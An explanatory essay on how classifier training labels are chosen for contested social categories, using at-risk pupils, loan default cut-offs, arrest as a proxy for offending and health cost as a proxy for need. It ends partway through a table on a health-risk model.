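# Who counts as a positive example when the training label is a contested social category

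## From a social category to a training label

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, loan applicants into good and bad risks, or comments into toxic and acceptable ones. In supervised learning, a common way to build one, developers collect past cases that someone has already sorted, and an algorithm, rather than a person, searches for a rule that reproduces the sorting from the recorded facts about each case. When there are two categories, one is by convention called the positive class and the other the negative class. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, write each training example as a pair (x, y), where x lists the attributes of the case and y is its class, 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

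Training labels are often hard to assign for social categories such as gang member, militant or bad borrower, because people who understand the term disagree about who belongs in the category. Everyone in the training data still has to be labeled 1 or 0, and the decision about who gets a 1 tends to fall to whoever can supply data to use as the label.

Suppose a secondary school with 1,000 pupils has money for a tutor who can take on forty of them, and the head wants a system that flags "pupils at risk". (The school is invented, but Nevada runs a similar system, and some real numbers below come from its records.) The attributes might be attendance, marks, detentions and changes of address. The label y is 1 for former pupils who turned out to be at risk and 0 for the rest. The algorithm fits a rule to the former pupils' data and uses it to score each current pupil, and the tutor takes the forty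 with the highest scores. To check the system, an analyst holds back some former pupils and counts how often the prediction matches the label. This procedure doesn't test whether the pupils labelled 1 really were at risk.

### From purpose to training set

The head and the governors choose the purpose. Here it is to use one tutor's time well, which limits the pupils the label should cover, since a tutor can help a pupil who is stuck on fractions but can do little for one whose family is about to lose its flat. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. One, who worked on a mathematics tutoring platform, chose the time span of his outcome by asking where a given change to the lessons could plausibly have an effect. A school that doesn't ask the same about its tutor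 may get an accurate list of pupils whom the tutor cannot help.

The next thing to define is the construct, which is what one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and risk of reoffending as examples. "At risk" is another, but the term doesn't specify what the student is at risk of. For a practice exercise, Guerdan and colleagues followed federal guidelines and took it to mean failing to reach basic proficiency in core subjects. Nevada's officials took it to mean not graduating with one's year group. A girl who attends every day but can barely read is at risk in the first sense and, if her school is lenient, perhaps not in the second. Whoever drafts the project brief chooses the meaning, quite possibly without noticing that there is a choice.

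The operational definition is the rule that says which observable facts make a case count as positive. The idea owes much to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than a set of operations. *Position* (2024), a paper on research methods in machine learning, notes the standard criticism that this reduces meaning to measurement. The criticism matters here because, if Bridgman was right, "at risk" simply means whatever the school's rule picks out, and the rule cannot be wrong.

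In practice, an analyst chooses the rule from the columns available. Guerdan and colleagues set an exercise that offered four: dropping out, a final-year average of C-minus or below, a suspension or expulsion, and course completion. Any of these would serve as a proxy label, a recorded fact used as the training label in place of the construct. A pupil with good marks who was expelled for fighting is a positive example under the suspension or expulsion rule but a negative example under the grade rule.

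A team may also replace one proxy with another several times. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a project at a company that sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, which the business staff equated with the chance that a dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads and only as rough ranges. Then the analysts heard that dealers cared about whether a score was above 500, so they tried to predict that instead. Each step seemed reasonable to the people involved, but the model did little better than chance even on this final task, and the company halted the project.

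Even with an operational definition, some cases are unclear, and the labelling rule has to give each of them a 1 or a 0. If a school's definition is "left without graduating", someone must decide how to label the pupil who moved abroad and the pupil who repeated a year. Often a single analyst decides, and the labels keep no record of the doubt. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a widely used mushroom dataset, drawn from a field guide, whose compiler labelled every species of "unknown edibility" as poisonous. That rule is sensible for deciding what to eat, but because the dataset has only two classes, its users can't tell the poisonous species from the unknown ones. Some labelling is done more carefully. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees worked with a vet to revise the rules for labelling animal diseases twenty to thirty times, checking them against clinical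 notes, and still accepted that about a tenth of the diseases would be labelled wrongly.

The number of pupils Nevada funded as at risk fell sharply after 2022, mostly because the state changed its definition. State law used to define an at-risk pupil mainly by eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches, and if 40% of a school's pupils were eligible, officials counted every pupil there. According to the Commission on School Funding's *At-Risk Definition History* (2024), this rule made 271,618 pupils at risk in 2021, over half of the state's total. The state then switched to software that scores each pupil's chance of graduating on time. The software uses roughly 70 data points and the records of earlier year groups, and officials flag the lowest fifth of scores (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, 2025). The number of pupils funded as at risk fell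 from 247,286 in the 2022 fiscal year to 63,325 in 2024, while funding for each rose from $243 to $3,137.

The Nevada Independent reported sharp criticism from school officials, and the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now (2024) objected that the state had worked backwards from the number of pupils it wanted to serve. Tanner and colleagues defend the general approach, arguing that an indicator tied to a particular outcome targets that outcome better than a broad demographic category does, and that flagging more pupils leaves less of a fixed budget for each. A limited budget is a fair reason to fund only the lowest fifth, but it is a poor guide to how many pupils are in trouble, because there is a lowest fifth however well or badly everyone is doing. It would be a mistake to later train a new model on the flag as though it recorded need.

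Someone then has to record the label. In a school this may be a form tutor, an office clerk or an examiner, and two of them can treat the same event differently. One teacher may record a shouting match as a major incident, while another just has a quiet word with the pupils. The school's efforts to help a pupil also affect the record. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a 1990s case in which researchers trained models on the deaths of pneumonia patients to help doctors decide whom to admit. One algorithm learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying, likely because doctors treated asthmatics more aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. Similarly, a pupil who got through the final year only because of a devoted teacher will be recorded as a 0, and the algorithm will learn that pupils like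 him need no help.

Last, the analyst chooses which years and which pupils go into the training set. Records may exist only for people whom somebody already suspected. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees built a model to spot patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. He then realised that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, whereas the clinic meant to use the model on everyone who came in. His team couldn't fix this and gave up. The school would have the same problem if it trained a model on pupils whom staff had sent for assessment and then used it to score all 1,000.

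### Pupils nobody marked

If the school takes its positive examples from the counsellor's referral list and gives everyone else a 0, the 0 means only that no one referred the pupil. Bekker and Davis make the same point about medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually don't list the ones a patient does not have. Many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, and a dataset that labels them healthy is wrong.

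To keep the two things apart, Bekker and Davis add a variable s, which is 1 if someone marked the case and 0 if not, while y remains the truth. An unmarked case may be a real negative or a positive that was never picked up. For a real positive with attributes x, the chance of getting a mark is

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

and the average of this over all real positives is the label frequency, c. If e(x) is the same for everyone, the damage is limited. A model trained on the marks will give chances that are too low, all by the same factor, and will still rank the pupils in the right order.

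The chance that an at-risk pupil is referred is rarely the same for everyone. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that the labelled cases may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Suppose 100 pupils in the school are at risk, 60 of them loud and 40 quiet. Staff refer half of the loud pupils and a tenth of the quiet ones, so the list holds 30 loud pupils and 4 quiet ones, and c is 0.34. Loud pupils are 60% of those at risk but 88% of the positive examples. The uneven referral rates can also distort the ranking. A quiet pupil with a 50% chance of being at risk has a 5% chance of referral (0.1 × 0.5), while a loud pupil with a 20% chance of being at risk has a 10% chance of referral (0.5 × 0.2). A model that predicts referral perfectly will rank the loud pupil first for tutoring, even though the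 quiet pupil is more likely to be at risk.

Statistical corrections for this exist, but they assume that every marked case is positive and that every case has a true y, known or not. The counsellor's list may well include a pupil whom half the staff would not call at risk, which would put both assumptions in doubt.

### Missing facts, vague edges and disputed meanings

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie contrasts two arguments about a picture. People who argue over whether it is painted in oils or tempera agree on what the words mean and differ over a fact. People who argue over whether it is a work of art may agree on every fact about it and differ over the proper use of the term. Gallie thought some arguments of the second kind are endless but still respectable, with real evidence and reasoning on each side.

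His illustration was a sport with no points and no judges, in which the "champions" are the team that plays the game best. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy, and each has supporters who sincerely call it the champions. From this he drew five conditions for an essentially contested concept:

- It is appraisive, meaning that it credits some valued achievement.
- The achievement is internally complex, although people judge its worth as a whole.
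- People can describe it in rival ways, by ranking its parts in different orders of importance.
- It is open: circumstances may change what counts, in ways that no one can lay down in advance.
- Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

Gallie added two further conditions to address the objection that such people are merely confused and are using one word for two things. First, all the parties must acknowledge the authority of a common exemplar, such as an admired team or tradition from which their versions descend. Second, it must be plausible that their continuing rivalry sustains or develops what was good in that exemplar. His real examples included art, democracy and social justice. Democracy, for instance, may mean chiefly that a majority can remove its government, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching office,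 or that they take a continuous part in political life.

Staff at the school may be unsure about a pupil for different reasons, and a rough way to tell these apart is to ask what would settle the question. If no one knows whether a boy sat his mathematics exam, a fact is missing and someone can look it up. If everyone agrees that poor attendance counts but not whether 89% is poor, the boundary is vague, and the staff can draw a line by convention. A third case is a boy with high marks who spends his evenings nursing his mother. The counsellor calls him plainly at risk, and the head of mathematics says he is doing fine. Both have the same file, and adding to it would not help, because they disagree about what "at risk" means. These kinds of doubt can also occur together. Gallie remarked that contested concepts are liable to be ambiguous and persistently vague.

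"At risk", "gang member" and "militant" do not strictly pass Gallie's test, because they credit no achievement and it is hard to name an exemplar that all their users look up to. Jacobs and Wallach use a looser definition, under which a construct is contested if it has several theoretical understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. In the same spirit, a category is contested if competent users dispute its proper boundaries, so that more facts alone do not end the dispute. *How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to analysing text as social data, goes further and argues that social and cultural concepts such as hate speech have no absolute ground truth.

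That may be too hasty as a general rule, because some of these disputes really are the confusion that Gallie's critic suspected. If the school kept separate flags for "behind in reading" and "trouble at home", much of the staff's disagreement might end. But it returns when the two lists together hold ninety names and there are only forty places, because the staff then disagree about who ought to come first. Jacobs and Wallach call this a debate about values, as distinct from a debate about how best to measure something whose meaning everyone agrees on, and they want people to conduct it openly rather than through a choice of formula.

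### Specification error

A model can flag the wrong pupil for two unrelated reasons. Its prediction may not match the label, or the label may not match the construct it is meant to measure. The first kind of error arises in optimisation, the fitting of a model to its labels. A familiar example is overfitting, in which the model learns chance patterns in last year's data that do not recur. Too small a training set causes similar errors. An analyst can detect these errors by testing the model on pupils who were not in the training data.

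Specification error is the gap between the construct and the label, and it exists before anyone trains a model. The usual test on held-back pupils does not reveal it, because those pupils were labelled in the same way as the others. Passi and Barocas note that if training and test cases are wrong in the same way, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. Perfect record-keeping would not remove the gap either. In the pneumonia case, the deaths were counted correctly, but the records showed who died under the care they actually got, and the doctors wanted to know who would die if all patients got the same care. Tal calls this target specification bias, a narrower term than specification error because he distinguishes it from faults in the labels themselves. When a category is contested, people also disagree about the construct. The counsellor and the head of mathematics hold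 different constructs, so the same label has two specification errors, and reducing one may increase the other.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) uses "conceptual overfitting" for the habit of using convenient labels to tie a complex construct to loosely related data. Despite the name, this is a specification error, and the standard remedies for overfitting would not fix it.

The two kinds of error are distinct, but people often accept more of one to reduce the other. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees set out to predict complications of diabetes, found heart trouble hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. Several interviewees had firm cut-offs for predictive performance but were flexible about how well the label fit the construct, partly because performance comes as a single number. In an example from Högberg and colleagues, a model that sorted Martian terrain into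 14 types was right 74% of the time, and after researchers merged the types into 5 classes, a new model scored 92%. The coarser map may or may not be detailed enough for a landing team, and the score doesn't measure that. Similarly, a school that replaces "unhappy" with "suspended" because suspensions are easier to predict may get a higher score without getting any better at identifying unhappy pupils.

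### Five views and three disputes

People who accept everything so far still disagree about who should count as a positive example. Some think a recorded outcome, such as a loan default or an arrest, is good enough. Others think an audit can find the right label by comparing what happens, and to whom, under several plausible labels. On a view from the social sciences, a label is a measurement, and its users have to validate it like any other. Some researchers want to keep disagreement over the category in the label instead of averaging it away, and critics think nobody should predict certain categories at all. These views differ on whether labels drift from evidence of what a person did towards evidence of association (whom the person knows, lives with or calls), whether the categories themselves widen over time, and whether more data or a better model can repair a label that was wrong from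 the start.

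## The view that a recorded outcome is good enough: loan default and arrest

A bank has records of which customers stopped paying, and a court can find out which released defendants the police arrested again. The case for training on such records is practical and fairly strong. Nobody has to judge a borrower's character, only check whether an instalment reached the bank by a certain date. Two clerks applying the same rule to the same account will get the same label, whereas two teachers may disagree about whether a pupil is at risk. An auditor can check the label against the ledger years later. A default also costs the bank money, which gives the bank a reason to notice that its model is poor, while a school may never find out that it has overlooked its quiet pupils.

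Some American law also tends to support this view. Caro, Gillis and Nelson explain in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (2025) that a lender may use an applicant's age in a scoring system if the system is "empirically derived" and statistically sound, and does not count old age against anyone.

People disagree about what a bad borrower is, and the phrase can suggest someone dishonest, reckless or unlucky. Botha, Beyers and de Villiers (2019), in *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios*, note that the industry crudely divides defaulters into those who won't pay and those who can't, but that lenders rarely record the reason. A fraudster and a man who lost his job therefore both get the label 1. A defender of recorded outcomes can accept this, since the bank loses the money either way and only wants to predict the loss. But someone still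 has to decide how late a payment must be before the borrower counts as bad.

### How late is too late

Lenders measure lateness in days past due and group accounts into bands of 30, 60, 90 days and so on. They watch each account for a set period, called the outcome window, before labelling it. *Banking retail consumer finance data generator* (Przanowski, 2011) gives a rule for simulated instalment loans, with windows of three to twelve months. An account is good if it was never more than one instalment behind, or if the customer paid off the loan. It is bad if it was ever more than three instalments behind (more than two, for the three-month window). Any other account is "indeterminate".

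Analysts commonly leave the indeterminate accounts out of training so that the algorithm compares clear cases. This makes the categories seem more distinct than they are. Some of next year's applicants will turn out to be middling payers, and the model will have to score them even though its training data included none. If the analyst also leaves the middling accounts out of the test, the results will overstate how well the model performs in use. Przanowski himself calls the indeterminate status questionable.

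To choose the cut-off for "bad", lenders often study roll rates, the shares of accounts that move from one band of lateness to another over a set time. They look for a point of no return, after which most accounts never recover. *A Markov Chain approach to determine the optimal performance period* (Choy and Ma, 2011) gives monthly rates from a real portfolio, limited to customers who had been late at least once. Of the accounts 30 days late, 33% were in a worse band a month later and 23% had improved or closed. Of those 60 days late, 55% were in a worse band and 12% had improved or closed. Choy and Ma concluded that the point of no return was 60 days.

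That reading is sensible, although 55% a month doesn't mark a sharp cutoff. Choy and Ma also warn that two analysts could draw different definitions from the same roll-rate chart, because each must choose how long to watch the accounts. The length of the window matters a good deal. In a sample of American credit files that Albanesi and Vamossy used for *Credit Scores* (2024), 7.8% of people were at least 90 days late on some debt in an average quarter, but 18.4% were that late at some time in the following eight quarters.

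The usual cut-off is 90 days, which Botha and colleagues say banks commonly used long before it became a standard in Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital. Basel II also counts a borrower as in default if the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely without some step such as selling the collateral. It lists signs of this, such as the bank writing down the debt or selling it at a loss. Botha and colleagues call the reasoning circular, because a bank takes those steps only after it has given up on the borrower. They also cite Ireland, where a legal peculiarity made it extremely difficult to recover money from defaulted mortgages between 2009 and 2013. Arrears grew so large that researchers began to model "deep defaults" of 360 days or more.

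European lenders now work from guidelines by the European Banking Authority. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) turned these into a label for customers of the Danish lender Nykredit. A borrower is a positive example if, in the 12 months after a chosen date, they fall more than 90 days behind on a material debt, go bankrupt, show significant financial difficulty or meet one of several other criteria. One of these is a "distressed restructuring", in which the lender eases the terms for a struggling borrower and the debt loses at least 1% of its present value. A couple who agree easier terms after an illness could therefore become a positive example without ever being 90 days late. The Authority reviewed the 1% threshold this year and kept it, and the amended guidelines were due to apply from 19 October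 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow reported in *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026).

Conventional American credit scores predict whether a person will be 90 days late on any debt within two years. Someone who keeps up for a year and first becomes 90 days late in month eighteen would be labeled 1 under that rule but 0 under the Danish one.

### One thousand borrowers and four labels

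A hypothetical example shows how much the cut-off matters. A lender follows 1,000 borrowers for two years. Half earn a monthly salary, and half have irregular earnings from freelance or seasonal work.

| Rule for a positive example | Positives | Irregular earners | Salaried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever 30 days late | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Ever 60 days late | 110 | 72 | 38 |
| Ever 90 days late | 70 | 41 | 29 |
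| Debt written off | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The bottom row has a fifth as many positives as the top row, and a different mix of people. Irregular earners are 70% of the positives under the 30-day rule and 50% under the write-off rule. A model trained on the 30-day rule, with income type as its only input, would predict a default risk of 28% for irregular earners and 12% for salaried ones. The same model trained on write-offs would predict 4% for both groups. Most of the difference comes from freelancers who pay late because their own clients pay late, but who do pay in the end.

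Write-offs are closest to the loss the lender cares about, but Choy and Ma give two reasons why lenders generally don't use them as the label. Write-offs are few, so the algorithm has little to learn from, and managers who want their portfolio to look healthy can manipulate them. Lenders usually compromise on an earlier mark, such as 90 days late. If the invented lender counted accounts that were never 30 days late as good and those that reached 90 days as bad, it would have 800 good accounts, 70 bad ones and 130 indeterminate ones. The indeterminate accounts, nearly twice as many as the bad ones, would be left out of the training data.

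The statistician David Hand argued in 2001 that the split between good and bad borrowers is inherently arbitrary, and Botha and colleagues take this to cast doubt on the whole effort of refining models to predict it. "Arbitrary" seems a little strong. No lender treats a payment three days late as a default, and the roll rates show that people 60 or 90 days behind are much more likely to fall further behind than people 30 days behind. The criticism is fair for borrowers who fall between two defensible cut-offs, and the invented portfolio has quite a lot of them.

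### Choosing the cut-off by financial loss

Botha and colleagues propose to settle the matter with money. Their procedure tries out each possible cut-off in turn and assumes that the lender gives up on a loan as soon as it crosses the line. In their main simulations the loss on such a loan is

loss = 0.4 × O + 0.7 × A

where O is the balance still to come and A is the accumulated arrears, both discounted to present value. A loan that never crosses the line gets the same treatment at the end of its term. The lender adds up the losses for each cut-off and picks the cheapest. A strict cut-off abandons people who would have resumed paying, while a lax one lets arrears build up on loans that will never recover.

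The researchers tested this on 10,000 simulated five-year loans. When they programmed borrowers to stop paying for good after falling four instalments behind, the cheapest cut-off was four. This result is a reassuring check on the method, but the researchers had built the answer into the simulation. In another run, each instalment had a fixed chance of being paid, and borrowers stopped paying for good after falling six behind. The procedure found that cut-off only when the chance of payment was between about 50% and 94%, so it would not help with a very safe or very risky portfolio. *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (2020) applied the idea to real mortgages from a large South African bank, where the best cut-off depended on the portfolio's past risk and on how the analysts forecast future payments.

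This is an improvement on copying a regulator's number, but the procedure is designed for debt collection. It finds the best time to stop waiting for a borrower to pay, which may not give the best label for deciding who gets a loan. It also counts only the lender's losses, leaving out those of a freelancer whose late payments become training data that leads lenders to refuse people like her.

A label-choice audit, which compares who gains and who loses under several plausible labels, would address her case. Such audits are best known from health care, where researchers compared health costs with measures of illness. Few appear to have been published on credit. In 2019, Botha and colleagues described variable default definitions as "largely unstudied". The earlier experiments they cite changed the definition or the window and measured predictive accuracy. In one, accuracy fell as the window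 lengthened, while short windows gave unstable default rates. These results don't show who would gain or lose a loan. A lender could find out with fairly little work by training the same model on its 30-day, 60-day, 90-day and write-off labels and listing the applicants whose approval decision changes.

### Applicants with no outcome

Such an audit would still leave out everyone the lender turned down. If the invented lender had 1,600 applicants and approved 1,000, the other 600 have neither a 1 nor a 0, because they had no loan to repay. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through or singled out. It is worse than an ordinary gap in the data because the lender rejected the missing people for looking different from those it approved.

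Reject inference is the credit industry's name for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. In a simple version, the analyst trains a model on the approved borrowers, uses it to predict an outcome for each refused applicant, and adds these predictions to the training set. The method assumes that a refused applicant would behave like an approved one with the same recorded attributes. This assumption may be wrong if a loan officer refused someone for an unrecorded reason, such as an unconvincing story about a job. The predictions also contain no new evidence about repayment. A lender could get real evidence by approving a random sample of people it would normally refuse, but it would have to pay for their defaults.

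Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used American mortgage data to estimate in two ways whether refused applicants would have repaid. The first used other debts, such as car loans, which a refused applicant may still have. Among approved applicants, default on these loans was closely correlated with default on the mortgage. The second used the timing of government examinations that check whether banks serve their local communities. Banks approve more mortgages just before an examination, so researchers can see whether some people the bank would have refused a few months earlier repay their loans.

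Using the first method, Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority and low-income applicants. They traced the gap mainly to sparse credit files and found that better models did little to close it. Albanesi and Vamossy disagree. They kept the conventional 90-day label, trained a machine-learning model on credit-report data, and raised accuracy from about 85% to 91% on a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters as riskier than non-defaulters. The new model improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and it generally ranked them as safer than the conventional score did. Their result is probably the best defense of the default label, because it suggests that much of the harm came from the scoring formula. But because both studies treat late payment as the correct label, neither can show whether a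 different cut-off would treat these borrowers better.

The lender's own interest, which was part of the case for this label, also discourages only one kind of error. Caro and colleagues point out that lenders bear the cost of lending to people who default, but are far less likely to bear the social cost of refusing people who would have repaid. A lender sees a wrong approval in its accounts within a year or two, but it rarely learns of a wrong refusal because the applicant usually goes elsewhere. But Caro and colleagues also stress that a loan someone can't repay often hurts the borrower as well as the bank, so looser lending is not automatically kinder.

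One way to avoid missing outcomes is to train on the lender's decisions, since every applicant gets a yes or a no. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, describe an earlier study that did this with American mortgage applications from 2019. Black applicants were already less likely to be approved, and the model increased that racial bias by over 13%. An approval is the lender's act, while a missed payment is mostly the borrower's. An arrest is partly the act of the person arrested and partly that of the police.

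### Arrest as a label for offending

Many American courts use risk assessment tools to estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS is the most widely discussed. Its guide for practitioners defines reoffending as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that the tool's developers trained it on arrests. A burglar who is never arrested is therefore a negative example, while a person arrested by mistake is a positive one.

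Arrest is plainly a poor label for some offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey figures in which Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. Defenders of the arrest label often concede this and, with good reason, argue only for using arrests for violent crime. The racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys. Several studies of violent incidents known to the police found that Black offenders were, if anything, less likely than white offenders to be arrested. Police also have much less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a stabbing than for cannabis possession.

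Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this fallback position in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. From police reports in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016, they kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. Over three-quarters were simple assaults. They calculated how often the police arrested the offender.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
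|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The gaps run in the opposite direction to those in the drug figures, so arrest records do not always overstate Black offending. Much of the difference comes from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the recorded offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the recorded offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

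Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the low rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations with their data. When they tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race with a statistical model, the size and even the direction of the effect changed with the victim's race and the place, so they drew no causal conclusion.

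For a known simple assault, e(x), the chance that a real positive gets a mark, as in the school counsellor example, is 0.26 in Memphis and 0.54 in Nashville. If two men, one in each city, both have a 40% chance of committing such an assault in the next two years, the man in Memphis has about a 10% chance of becoming a positive example and the man in Nashville about 22%. A model trained on both cities would tend to treat people like the Memphis man as safer, although the two men are equally dangerous. e(x) also varies by offence. Because arrests for rape are rare, Fogliato and colleagues warn that these tools may underestimate the risk from sex offenders and nudge judges towards leniency.

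The study has limits, most of which the researchers point out. The 16 states are not representative of the country, the data record most Hispanic people as white, and some police agencies may not report incidents that ended without an arrest. The data also cover only crimes that the police knew about, which in 2019 included about two in five violent victimisations, according to a national survey of victims. The true chance that an assault leads to an arrest is therefore lower than the table suggests.

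### What researchers have found since

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how the gap between crime and arrest affects risk scores. They calculated four risk scores in current use for a sample of 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, Black people scored higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points of each scale, which looks fairly small.

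They then used national surveys to estimate the crimes missing from the records. If police make an arrest for one in ten offences of some type in some group, 20 arrests imply 200 offences, 180 of them unseen. The researchers assigned a share of these unseen offences to people in the sample and matched them again, this time on estimated offending. The gap in scores rose to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. This result depends on much guesswork, because national surveys may not fit one Texan county and nobody knows who committed the unseen crimes. It still shows that comparing people by arrests can hide a bias in the arrests.

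This seems to conflict with the lower arrest rates for Black offenders that Fogliato and colleagues found, but the results probably differ because the studies covered different offences. Zilka and colleagues included drug use and drink-driving, which police often discover through patrols and stops, while the earlier study looked only at violence. If so, no single correction for race would work. Scaling down every Black defendant's score would correct for drug arrests but could make the error worse for robbery.

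Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further, arguing that because rearrest is a biased measure, a model that gets worse at predicting it need not get worse at predicting dangerous behaviour. They adjusted a model built on the COMPAS data so that it rated Black and other defendants as high-risk at similar rates. Measured against the recorded outcome, its accuracy fell by about 31% for Black defendants and 5% for the rest. Critics of such adjustments usually treat a drop like this as a harm to public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that the drop doesn't prove harm, but it doesn't rule harm out either. They say that reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist, and without it nobody can show that the adjusted model predicts danger better.

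Arrest labels are selective in the same way as loan outcomes. A defendant jailed until trial cannot be rearrested on the street, so Zilka and colleagues note that developers can evaluate the tools only on people whom a judge released. Errors in arrest data also enter the model twice, through the label and through the defendant's past arrests, which are among the main inputs. Where police patrol heavily, people have both more prior arrests and more rearrests, and this correlation looks like predictive skill. In such cases, adding information can make a model less accurate. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes a simulated example in which a model does better without the defendant's neighbourhood.

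Defenders can narrow the label further, since the racial gaps for murder and rape were small. But murders were less than 0.3% of the incidents that Fogliato and colleagues studied, and most of the recorded rapes led to no arrest, so defenders face a choice like the lender's between a few clear write-offs and many doubtful late payments. Tools for a single offence, such as violence against a partner, already exist and avoid some of the mixing of offences.

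Another reply is that judges have to make predictions anyway, and their unaided guesses may be worse than a tool's. Zilka and colleagues cite research in which statistical predictions beat those of judges and probation officers. They also cite a study of Virginia, where neither the crime rate nor the incarceration rate changed after judges began using a risk tool, though it is unclear how much attention the judges paid to it. Even if a tool clearly beat judges, it would usually have done so at predicting recorded outcomes, which would not settle whether it predicts crime better.

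The most modest reply is to call the score a chance of rearrest. This would be more honest, and it would remove the specification error on paper, because the label and the stated construct would match. The judge would still have to work out what the score means for public safety. A 10% chance of rearrest for assault indicates more danger in Memphis than in Nashville, and a judge can allow for that only if she knows how often the local police make an arrest after an assault.

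## The view that the right label can be found by audit: health need and health cost

The judge would not have to allow for local arrest rates if the score predicted violence itself. That may not be possible for violence, but in some other fields the records already contain a better label than the one the developers chose. The health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and their colleagues argue that many harmful models accurately predict the wrong label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, add that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others because it is a form of specification error, which tests on held-back cases do not reveal.

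### A score trained on cost

The main evidence for this view comes from American "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital. They had its scores for 2013 to 2015 and the patients' insurance claims and medical records. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients. The hospital automatically identified for the programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred anyone above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would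 help.

The tool used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more to treat and the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), that cost is an efficient summary of someone's needs and is available in many datasets without any cleaning. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used algorithms.

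The tool predicted cost well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only cost would have passed it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers then counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Clinic and laboratory measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

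The gap arises because the hospital system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference is $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several reasons, including problems with transport and childcare, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost correctly for both groups will underestimate how ill the Black patients are.

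In the study's best-known result, a simulation that removed the bias raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers kept swapping white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict, which nobody could have known in advance. The 46.5% figure therefore indicates the size of the problem, but a hospital that changes its label should expect a smaller shift.

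### The same model with three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models, which differed only in their label, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another predicted "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

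| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
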